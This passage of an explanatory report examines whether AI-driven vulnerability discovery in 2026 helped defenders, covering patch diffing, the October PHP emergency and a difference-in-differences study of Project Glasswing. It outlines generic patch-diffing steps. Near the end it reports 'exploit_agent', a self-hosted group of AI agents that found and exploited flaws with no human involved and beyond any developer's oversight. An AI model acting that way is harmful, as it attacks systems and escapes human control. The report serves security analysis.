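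The formula is too kind to the repairs in one respect. It assumes that a patch gives nothing away, whereas attackers can study a patch to learn about the flaw. Write *u* for the share of systems updated, *p* for the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw without help, and *r* for the chance that an attacker has it once the patch is public. Without a patch, every system faces the risk *p*. With one, the risk is *r*, but only for the systems that have not been updated. The gain from each repair is then:

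**gain = *p* − (1 − *u*) × *r***

If the patch reveals nothing to attackers, *r* equals *p* and the gain is *u* × *p*, as in the simpler formula. With half of systems updated and *p* at 5.7%, the gain disappears once *r* reaches 11.4%. Above that, publishing the patch does more harm than good in the first year. With *p* at 50%, the gain would disappear only if attackers worked out every flaw from its patch. Project Zero now assumes that attackers can do this, at least as a working model. Even then, the loss would be temporary for most software, since more users install the patch over time.

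The argument that finding and fixing flaws in bulk benefits defenders is strongest if attackers are already about to find those flaws, which is also when everyone should be most worried.

### Does fixing flaws use up the supply?

Repairs could also help through what people in the field call depletion. If a program has a limited number of flaws, each repair leaves fewer for attackers to find, including attackers who would never have found the repaired flaw.

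Eric Rescorla looked for signs that searching for flaws depletes the supply in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If it did, people should have found fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it aged. His data on several operating systems showed no clear decline in the rate of discovery, and he could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for years. He concluded that there was little evidence that finding and publishing flaws made users safer, given that publication also helps attackers.

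A high rediscovery rate is some evidence that the supply of flaws is small enough for fixes to reduce it noticeably. Two people who pick flaws at random from an enormous supply will rarely pick the same one. Suppose each finds 100 flaws in the same program, and 20 are on both lists. The second person found 20% of the first person's flaws, so they probably found about 20% of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 500. If only five were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 2,000. Fixing one person's 100 flaws would remove about 20% of the supply in the first case and 5% in the second.

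If searchers picked flaws at random, the 15% to 20% overlap that Herr and colleagues found would suggest that defenders could noticeably reduce the supply. But searchers tend to find the same easy flaws, so the overlap can be large even when thousands of difficult ones remain. A stronger model may then find flaws that earlier searchers missed, making the supply seem to grow again.

curl looks like a case of real depletion. According to @IT, its developers had merged 200 to 300 bug fixes based on AI tools' findings in the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan. Stenberg put the smaller haul from Mythos Preview down partly to this, since new bugs become harder to find as the team fixes the easier ones. By November, Anthropic's scanner was sending him findings so "trivial" that he was thinking of leaving the programme.

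The results for Firefox and Linux are less encouraging than those for curl. OpenAI's model found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had repaired hundreds with the help of other models. The search of the Linux kernel, which researchers have studied for decades, found 588 previously unknown flaws. The scanned curl code is less than half a percent of the kernel's size, so a few hundred repairs can make a visible difference there. In a program with millions of lines, where developers add new code every week, the same number of repairs might barely reduce what an attacker can find.

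## From a reported flaw to a protected system

Several groups have to act in turn before a reported flaw stops being dangerous, and they rarely work for the same organisation. Each can shorten its own delay but has little control over the others'.

| Delay | Who can shorten it | How |
|---|---|---|
| From discovery to report | The AI developer and its reviewers | More reviewers, or maintainers who agree to check findings themselves |
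| From report to patch | Maintainers, and whoever pays them | More paid time and fewer bad reports |
| From patch to usable package | Linux distributions, hosting companies, product makers | Private access to the patch before its release |
| From package to installation | Whoever runs the machine | Automatic updates and shorter testing |
| No patch for an old version | The owner | Replacing the software or cutting it off from the internet |

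### Maintainers with too many reports

In May 2026 Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws. Reporting them faster might not have helped. Several maintainers had told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic also said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The unpatched flaws would probably take longer, because the average presumably covers only those that maintainers had already patched. These were a small minority at the time, and the slowest repairs were still unfinished.

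Companies can repair their own code more easily because they can assign a paid engineer at once and, if they also run the software, install the patch themselves. Anthropic says this is a large part of why customers of its scanning product patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. It also reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, has a team of one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Between July and October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*.

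PHP was short of staff, and its developers also could not agree on how to fix one flaw. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing the language, though a limited budget narrowed the scope, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing the audit's findings, a developer noticed that PHP could leave half-built data behind when it ran out of memory. Nobody knew how to exploit this, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to third-party extensions. The team wanted consensus, so the work stalled. The Foundation later blamed a "structural failure" in its decision-making and resources, as ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports in Spanish.

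### How attackers recover a flaw from its patch

Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the software before and after the change, a technique called patch diffing. Suppose the program from the earlier example, which stored names of up to 16 characters, receives its sound patch, the line `if (n > 16) return -1;`. An attacker would proceed roughly like this:

1. **Get both versions.** Old versions usually remain on download sites, and on every machine that nobody has updated.
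2. **Find what changed.** With open-source code, a line-by-line comparison is enough. With a compiled program, the attacker uses a tool that turns machine code into readable instructions and matches the functions in the two versions.
3. **Work out what the change prevents.** The new line shows that the old version accepted names longer than 16 characters. The copying code below it shows why that was dangerous.
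4. **Find a way in.** The attacker looks for something an outsider can use to reach this code, such as a sign-up form.
5. **Build the attack.** The attacker sends long names to a private copy of the old version and adjusts them until the result is useful.

Attackers can locate the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the code before and after the patch. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* says they routinely do this within hours of a release. AI agents can help with the later steps of reconstructing the flaw, which resemble the search for a new flaw except that the location is already known. Publishing a patch therefore starts a race between attackers reconstructing the flaw and users installing the fix.

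Firewall rules can also reveal a flaw. A web application firewall blocks malicious requests before they reach a site, so it can protect machines that have no patch yet. But an attacker can send it many slightly different requests, see which ones it blocks, and infer what the rule is meant to block.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP's unresolved memory problem became urgent after the Foundation asked Calif, a security firm, to audit the language with OpenAI's tools. The audit began on 30 July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. On 11 August, a Calif researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol reported that an outsider could use the problem to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another attack route on 24 August, and OpenAI reported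 more in September.

The repair became the team's top priority and still took 71 days, partly because it required major changes to the PHP engine. A strict 30-day deadline, like the one Project Zero plans for 2028, would have expired on 10 September with no patch available. This case supports the maintainers who objected to shorter deadlines, although the repair was unusually hard.

The team planned to release the patch on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Until then, the organisations preparing for it were under an embargo, an agreement to keep the details secret. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the Foundation's account of how the embargo failed. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon and Cloudflare on what they saw on their networks. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, named after the nickname for the two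 flaws, covers Cloudflare's defences.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to use the exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers | Richter |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread on forums and social media, with some false details | Mynavi News |
| 19:30 | PHP issues an advance warning and moves the release forward by a day | Mynavi News |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working; copies spread after it is deleted | Mynavi News |
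| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest exploit code that Amazon identified that day appears | Richter |
| About 04:00 to 14:00 | Cloudflare records thousands of attempted attacks | Richter |
| About 05:00 | Cloudflare's firewall rules go live | The Vanguard USA |
| 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases software containing the fix | Mynavi News |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the patches | Mynavi News |
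| 14:45 | Attempts since the release reach tens of thousands | Richter |
| 16:00 | Attempts reach hundreds of thousands, and later millions | Richter |

The advance warning was deliberately vague. According to Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026), it gave the severity as 9.2 out of 10 and advised administrators to prepare, but did not describe the flaws or identify the affected versions. The first leak was mostly a misunderstanding. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant who had posted the CVE numbers apologised and explained that a contact had said there was no embargo.

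The Foundation criticised Chainguard for letting attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive replied that he had consulted several researchers and released the fix to everyone, not just customers. The early release probably helped attackers, but it can't have caused the first exploits, which appeared more than five hours before it. The video may have contributed to those exploits. Hindustan Times reported that it helped others, who were using AI, work out the flaw.

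The leaks on 20 and 21 October came too late to explain the attempt on the 17th. Amazon thinks an attacker was probably responsible but does not know where they got the exploit. The case for searching PHP with AI looks very different depending on the source. If someone leaked the exploit, it came from the defenders' own research, but if the attacker found the flaw independently, the defenders had found it only just in time.

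Governments treated the danger as immediate. The US National Security Agency advised owners to take systems offline if they could not patch them promptly, according to The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026). Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. These shutdowns gave administrators time to patch but cut off services that people were relying on.

About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some experts concluded that the danger had been overblown. A real attack is difficult partly because the attacker must know the exact version and build of PHP on the server. But emergency patches, firewalls and shutdowns may also have prevented break-ins, and the low total doesn't show how much was due to these measures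 and how much to the difficulty of the attack.

### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

In an AFP interview carried in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says a demonstration exploit used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach the kits criminals use. He says this now takes hours or days. He also puts the share of flaws that attackers ever exploit at 5% or 6%, with no sign of an increase. These figures are his estimates, and he cites no study for them.

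The most prominent cases of 2026 fit his account of speed. A working exploit for Copy Fail, the Linux flaw, was public within 24 hours. In July the makers of WordPress, the website software, patched two flaws that together let outsiders take over a site. Tenable reports that exploits appeared within hours of disclosure and that several security firms confirmed attacks within days. In the PHP case, exploits came before the patch. These were all severe flaws in very common software, so they are weak evidence of how fast attackers exploit an ordinary one.

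If the number of known flaws kept growing, defenders would face more exploited flaws even at a constant exploitation rate. At 5%, another 10,000 published flaws would mean 500 more that attackers use. Defenders would also have to find the patches for those 500 among thousands of others. In the same week as the PHP emergency, administrators also had to deal with serious flaws in GitLab, a tool for software developers, and in the Java programming language.

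### How many systems receive the patch

By 19 November, four weeks after the PHP patches came out, more than half of the over 50 million exposed servers still lacked them, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). By then, suspected China-linked hackers had already used the flaws to break into a network affiliated with the US government.

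The Censys figure is approximate. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives estimates of exposure from about two million to more than five million hosts, perhaps because they count machines rather than every service. Scanners also often judge a server by the version number it reports, but some servers report none, and a supplier can add a security fix to an old version without changing the number. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that external scans gave misleading results "in both directions". Even so, the figure is close to the earlier guess that half of systems install a patch.

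Some website owners could not simply install the update. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* put 27% of PHP sites on version 7 and 7.7% on version 5, both too old for an official release with the fix. (Tom's Hardware puts 73% on version 7, possibly by subtracting the 27% from 100%.) PHP's maintainers made minimal source-code fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), but someone had to build and install them. Customers whose websites shared a server with others had to wait for their hosting company to install the fix.

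PHP is also built into other products, whose owners may not know it is there. Most of the confirmed break-ins involved Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Owners of such devices depend on the manufacturer for a patch, as with the routers that contain wolfSSL. Hospital scanners and water-plant controls can be even harder to patch, because operators may be unable to stop them for an update.

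In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in the power, water, healthcare and hardware sectors. It also promised, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the patches. This may help manufacturers produce patches sooner, but a water company would still need a safe time to install them.

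### What defenders have tried

**Paying for help.** In 2026 the PHP Foundation formed a larger security team and began working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that Anthropic also supports. The team uses AI models to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision. PHP repaired the flaw it had known about since 2024, but the discovery of a working exploit had also forced a decision, so the extra staff were not the only reason for the repair. OpenAI's Patch the Planet began by assigning full-time Trail of Bits engineers to 19 open-source projects, according to OpenNET's *OpenAI запустила инициативу Patch the Planet*.

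A PHP Foundation engineer scanned software only for maintainers who asked, and gave them tests that reproduced the problems. The maintainers judged the findings and decided when to fix and disclose them. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports only one negative response from a maintainer. That reception is encouraging, but how many flaws the maintainers then fixed, and how quickly, would matter more.

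**Warning more organisations in advance.** After the PHP emergency, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for handling critical flaws in widely used software. Maintainers and researchers first test a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it. They then give selected distributors and security companies time to prepare, involve governments, warn more operators, and help with installation once the patch is out. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) says each participant would receive only the information it needs for its job. That should limit the damage from a leak, but PHP had to change its schedule after little more than two CVE numbers had spread. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance early warning against the risk of leaks.

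**Updating automatically.** WordPress forced automatic updates on affected sites in July, so the sites didn't have to wait for their owners to act. Wordfence released firewall protection the same day, according to its *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Neither Wordfence's timeline nor Tenable's account gives the share of sites that updated before attackers reached them. WordPress can update only its own code, not the PHP it runs on, which the hosting company usually manages.

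Many businesses avoid automatic updates because a patch might break something. Daniel thinks they now have to weigh that risk against the danger of waiting. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a failure that costs $1 million, for an expected cost of $10,000. If a successful attack would cost $50 million, waiting a week to test the patch is worse than installing it immediately once the chance of such an attack that week exceeds 0.02%.

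Automatic updates don't help machines whose owners have lost administrative access. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators that own such systems, or have authority to manage them, should be allowed to use a vulnerability to get back in and install the patch. This could get patches to those machines, but a mistake could shut down equipment that nobody is on hand to restart.

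## Measured effects on defenders and attackers

Measuring whether AI models have made anyone safer requires data on both attacks and repairs, which few studies have. The most thorough so far, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, November 2026), compared firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with firms that did not. Mosk found that access led to many more disclosed flaws, but could not detect a change in how many flaws attackers exploited.

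### How the comparison works

Disclosures were rising across the software industry in 2026, so a before-and-after comparison of the Glasswing firms alone would overstate the model's effect. Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at firms without access from the change at firms with it. He measured the changes in logarithms, so the subtraction amounts to dividing one growth factor by the other. If disclosures tripled at firms with access and rose by half at the others, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5). This estimate is right only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without access.

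The 13 firms with access were IBM, which joined in May, and Glasswing's twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, chosen because Anthropic's terms barred them from its models throughout. A second group was 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Comparisons with this group stop in May 2026 because some of them may have gained access when Glasswing expanded in June.

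For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, the main equation is:

**log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error**

N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in the firm's products, and access is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before that. The firm effect controls for lasting differences in firm size, and the month effect controls for anything that raised disclosures at all firms in a given month. The proportional change in disclosures is *e*^β − 1, so the main estimate of 0.784 corresponds to an increase of 119%.

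### More disclosures at the firms with access

| Outcome | Coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosed flaws, against Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% |
| High-impact flaws | 0.919 | +151% |
| Flaws an outsider can exploit without an account | 0.747 | +111% |
| Memory-safety flaws, which AI finds most easily | 0.642 | +90% |
| All flaws, with more weight on firms that disclose many | 1.136 | +211% |
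| All flaws, allowing for a separate change from February 2026 | 0.486 | +63% |
| All flaws, against the 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May only | 0.339 | +40% |

The 119% increase corresponds to about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, compared with 29 before the launch. The estimate is imprecise because only 13 firms had access. A test using only the variation among those 13 gives a range of about 40% to 240%.

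The extra flaws were not mostly trivial. The label "high-impact" is generous, since it covers any flaw whose potential damage is above the median for all CVEs, but Mosk got similar results when he counted only the top quarter. He also checked whether the firms were just releasing old reports they had held back. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the flaws were new discoveries.

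Growth varied widely between firms. Google went from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, and Microsoft went from about 100 to 592, while the Linux Foundation rose only from 8.9 to 9.5. The main equation weights every firm equally, so its estimate is much lower than the one that gives more weight to firms with many disclosures.

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar surge with a simpler method. It counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large software and hardware makers and open-source projects. The total was around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, while the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. These totals change as severity ratings are revised after publication. *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (Epoch AI,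 2026), the first edition of the series, had put June at about 1,500. The count has no comparison group, so it shows the size and timing of the surge but not how much of it Mythos Preview caused.

### How much of the increase came from Mythos Preview?

Anthropic chose the partners, which included some of the richest software companies in the world. They might have searched their code harder in 2026 even without the new model. Mosk found no significant difference in trend between the two groups before the partners had access, and a test using a pretend launch date a year earlier showed an effect of only −3%. These checks make it less likely that slow, steady differences between the groups explain the result, but they cannot rule out something else that affected large American firms that same spring.

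One candidate is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026 and which Chinese firms also could not use. Allowing for a separate change at the Glasswing firms from February onwards reduces the estimated effect of Mythos Preview from 119% to 63%. This reduction is probably too large, because the Glasswing firms were already using Mythos Preview in March and the adjustment counts that early use as part of the February change.

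The increase was 40% when measured against the 26 large firms outside China, which are more like the Glasswing firms. This comparison covers a short period, which explains much of the difference from the estimates against Chinese firms. Those were also modest at first (about 27% and 68% in the first two months of access). Oracle, one of the 26 firms, disclosed about 28 flaws a month before the launch and about 719 a month from June to September, a bigger jump than Google's. Oracle may have been among the organisations that Anthropic admitted in June, but if it was not, its increase shows that a firm can multiply its disclosures without Mythos Preview.

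Reports from outsiders also raise doubt about how much of the increase came from the model. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its disclosed flaws per month. Afterward they found 32, which is the best evidence that the model itself mattered. But outsiders' findings rose from 18 per month to 54, a larger absolute increase, and nearly all of these people lacked the model, though some may have worked for other Glasswing firms. Public models or the publicity around Mythos Preview probably led many of them to start looking for flaws.

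Money is another explanation, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which gave the partners the means to run a better model at great length. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that the model was clearly far ahead at building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage at finding flaws on a fixed budget was less certain. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. This matters a good deal for claims about what this particular model adds, but hardly at all for claims about Glasswing as a programme, since the partners received both the model and the credits.

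Disclosures also rose well beyond the firms in the programme. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), organisations of all kinds published 4,417 CVEs in February, 5,923 in March and 17,004 in October. Only about an eighth of the CVEs in Mosk's sample affect a Glasswing firm.

### The Chinese comparison

Chinese firms are a useful comparison because they certainly lacked Mythos Preview, but they differ from the Glasswing firms in other ways. They averaged fewer than one disclosed flaw a month, and five companies, mostly makers of routers and other devices, accounted for about two thirds of the total. When Mosk kept only the 27 best-known Chinese firms, the estimated increase fell to about 90%. The Chinese firms also had their own AI models, so the study compares Mythos Preview with weaker tools rather than with no AI.

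China also requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. Strict rules don't bias the comparison as long as they stay the same. A crackdown after April would have seriously biased it by lowering Chinese disclosures and making the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk found no sign of a crackdown. Chinese firms issued 62 CVEs a month for their own products after the launch, up from 46, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. He could not check for flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

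A smaller distortion came from VulDB, an organisation that is independent of the Chinese government and assigns many of the identifiers for Chinese products. It issued 172 of these identifiers in April but only 18 in July, before its output recovered in August. This made Chinese totals artificially low during part of the Glasswing firms' surge, which may have raised the estimate somewhat.

### Repairs kept pace with disclosures

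If maintainers were overwhelmed, repairs should have slowed down as disclosures doubled. Mosk tested this with 658 flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, passes them to vendors, and records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor shipped a fix. Glasswing firms' repair time fell by an estimated 28% relative to other vendors. The fall was not statistically significant, but the data make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. Linux distributions also kept up, releasing fixes a median of one day after a flaw's publication.

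These results cover only flaws that had been both fixed and disclosed, so they leave out any still waiting for a fix. That omission is large, since Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. The firms may therefore have had many flaws left to repair, even though they repaired disclosed flaws at the usual speed.

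### Outside researchers moved to other code

Many companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards to outsiders who report flaws. When a company finds its own flaws first, outsiders can earn less. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and compared them by how much of their work that year was on Glasswing firms' software.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had not worked on it, and about 2.4 times as many in the products of other non-Chinese firms. Researchers were no more likely to stop working altogether. This shift may have benefited defenders, because firms without the model gained some of the attention that the Glasswing firms no longer needed. A count of the model's own findings would not include this benefit.

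The 57% decline is small in absolute terms. Most researchers report very few flaws, so even for those who specialised in Glasswing code it amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years. It is also a relative figure. Established specialists fell behind while the total number of flaws that outsiders reported to Glasswing firms tripled, mostly because of newcomers. Some of the shift may also have begun before the launch, since the specialists' reports on Glasswing code were already gradually declining during 2025.

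### Fewer exploited flaws, or just more flaws?

Mosk measured attacks by combining CISA's catalogue of flaws exploited in the wild with a larger one kept by VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.92 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

Chinese firms are a poor comparison for this result. In the period studied, attackers exploited only eight of their flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also tends to surface late, a median of 175 days after publication, whereas for Glasswing firms it typically appears on the day of publication. The 26 large non-Chinese firms are a better comparison because evidence of attacks on them appears about as quickly as for Glasswing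 firms. Relative to them, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within three months fell by 1.24 percentage points from 1.9%, again a drop of about two thirds.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall because attackers exploit fewer flaws or because firms disclose more. Attackers exploited about 6.5 flaws a month across the Glasswing firms both before and after the launch. Adding up the firms' disclosures gives a rough estimate of the effect on the share.

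| | Before the launch | April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | 343 | 675 |
| Exploited within three months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Exploited share | 1.9% | 1.0% |

The share halves even with no attacks prevented. The regression estimates a fall of two thirds, but a fall of half is well within its margin of error. Mosk agrees that the lower probability "reflects dilution", so the headline fall of two thirds is not evidence that attacks became rarer.

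The steady number is more informative but still very uncertain. Relative to the 26 large firms, the number of flaws exploited within three months fell by an estimated 34%, with a 95% range from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. That range is consistent with both a large benefit and a moderate harm. Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. This is true for exploitation within three months, but for exploitation within one month the same calculation gives an upper limit of a 164% increase.

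These figures still contain some good news for defenders. Publishing hundreds of extra flaws could have given attackers more opportunities, but there is no sign that attackers used them, even though a standard scoring system predicted that they were about as likely to use the extra flaws as earlier ones. Working exploit code also became public for more of the Glasswing firms' flaws, roughly in proportion to disclosures.

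Mosk thinks attackers may have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws from whatever is available. This would explain why the extra disclosures did no visible harm, but it would also make the benefit smaller, because attackers who already have more flaws than they can use would still have plenty after a few hundred were removed.

The study also counts flaws rather than victims. The number of victims depends heavily on how many users installed the patch, which Mosk could not observe. Access to the model could have reduced break-ins without changing the number of exploited flaws if the firms' customers patched faster. It could also have left more customers exposed if they fell behind on a growing list of updates.

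### Flaws already under attack when disclosed

Finding flaws early should help most with zero-days that attackers are already using. Mosk found that the chance of a Glasswing firm's flaw already being under attack when disclosed fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the other large firms. One possible explanation is that the model found flaws before attackers could use them.

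However, this share would have fallen even if the model had no effect on attackers. Firms often learn of a zero-day because they detect an attack, whereas a model can find flaws by reading code, without needing an attack to reveal them. Adding many flaws found by models lowers the share almost automatically. Mosk controlled for each flaw's type and severity but could not control for how it was found.

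The number of zero-days did not change detectably, although it should also have fallen if the model were finding vulnerabilities before attackers did. The estimate is a fall of 29%, but the range runs from a fall of 73% to a rise of 84%. The Glasswing firms normally have only about four zero-days a month, or about eight in the two months after the launch that this comparison covers. If zero-days arrive independently, chance alone would produce four or fewer in two months about one time in ten. Before April, attackers had also already prepared most of the zero-days used in 2026, so any benefit would take time to appear.

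Mosk concludes in the abstract that frontier AI "helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". This is literally true of the extra flaws, but Mosk is more careful in the discussion, accepting that attackers were not using those flaws and that fixing them therefore does not show that defenders beat attackers to them.

### How often attackers exploit flaws found by AI

Another approach is to count how many of the flaws found with AI help are exploited by attackers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 such flaws, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. According to DIGIT, VulnCheck's November count showed that attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. The Hacker News identifies the two as flaws in Ghost, a publishing system, and Rejetto HTTP File Server, a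 file-sharing program.

The lower exploitation rate for Anthropic's flaws is weak evidence. At a rate of 1.3%, about six of the 442 would have been exploited, and two or fewer would happen by chance about 7% of the time. About a third of the 442 had also been public for less than two months, since VulnCheck had counted only 300 in late September. Attackers often take longer than that to exploit a flaw. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the median time from disclosure to first confirmed exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 the year before.

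The low exploitation rate could mean that patches arrived in time, or that attackers never wanted these flaws, in which case fixing them prevented few attacks. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck takes the more hopeful view, saying in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that frontier models are so far more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The figures are evidence against widespread attacks on newly disclosed flaws, but they do not measure how many attacks the patches prevented.

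Google's figure for the share of flaws exploited is ambiguous in the same way. Its threat intelligence group found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). An editorial in the Times Leader cites this figure in arguing that defenders "appear to have at least a temporary advantage". But the share was similarly low before Mythos Preview. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025, and Epoch AI's table lists about 47,800 CVEs for that year, which gives roughly 0.27%.

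Some of the disclosures in Google's total are also weak evidence of danger. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* notes that the total includes about 5,000 Linux kernel entries, none of them exploited zero-days. Removing them all would raise the exploited share only to about 0.25%, so the number of exploited flaws is the more important part of Google's data.

The number of flaws that attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Among flaws that Google rates as high risk, the total rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in those eight months. These figures don't clearly show an advantage for defenders, although attacks might have risen even more without the repairs. Google warns in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that a single campaign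 or a vendor's release schedule can easily move such small monthly counts.

VulnCheck disagrees with Google about the trend. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. The two organisations use different catalogues, and the choice of catalogue greatly affects the count. According to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, CISA's list added 82 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and a list kept by Flashpoint, a security company, had 239 for the same period. VulnCheck had 495, including 148 that were more than a year old when evidence of exploitation first appeared.

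Rates from different catalogues therefore should not be compared. Anthropic's 0.45% is about a third of VulnCheck's overall rate, which could suggest that attackers avoid the flaws Anthropic finds, but it is about twice Google's, which could suggest that attackers favor them.

### What attackers gained over the same months

Attackers have also used AI to find and exploit flaws, but the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which drew on the company's investigations of break-ins and on its Gemini model, reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped an attacker develop. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that, according to the company's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

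By November Google had found a more automated system, which Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes as a group of AI agents called exploit_agent running on an exposed server. The agents did their own patch diffing and could then launch an attack without a person's help. Google called it the first observed attack in which an AI system found and exploited flaws independently. The attackers hosted the models themselves, so no developer could monitor them or switch them off.

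A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, CVE-2026-1731, shows how a discovery by defenders can help attackers. The AI research agent Hacktron found the flaw. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Google regards such cases as an early indicator and not yet a trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

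Most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public, and Google suggests attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits faster. Exploited zero-days rose less, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, though there were 22 in August alone. The yearly total had been fairly stable before 2026. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025 and between 60 and 100 in each of the four years before. By the end of August, 2026 had nearly matched the whole of 2025. It is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI, since investigators can see that someone exploited a flaw but often cannot tell how the attacker found it.

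None of this can be combined with Mosk's estimates to calculate a net effect. He could compare firms with and without a particular model because companies publish their flaws and Anthropic named its partners. Attackers publish nothing, and nobody knows which of them use AI, so attackers with and without it cannot be compared. Investigators also learn only about the attacks they detect. Google, for example, could describe exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed.

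The study also covers a period when the Glasswing firms had Mythos Preview and attackers did not, so its results apply to that head start. Mosk expects that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the abilities of both sides.

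## Training for defensive skill without offensive skill

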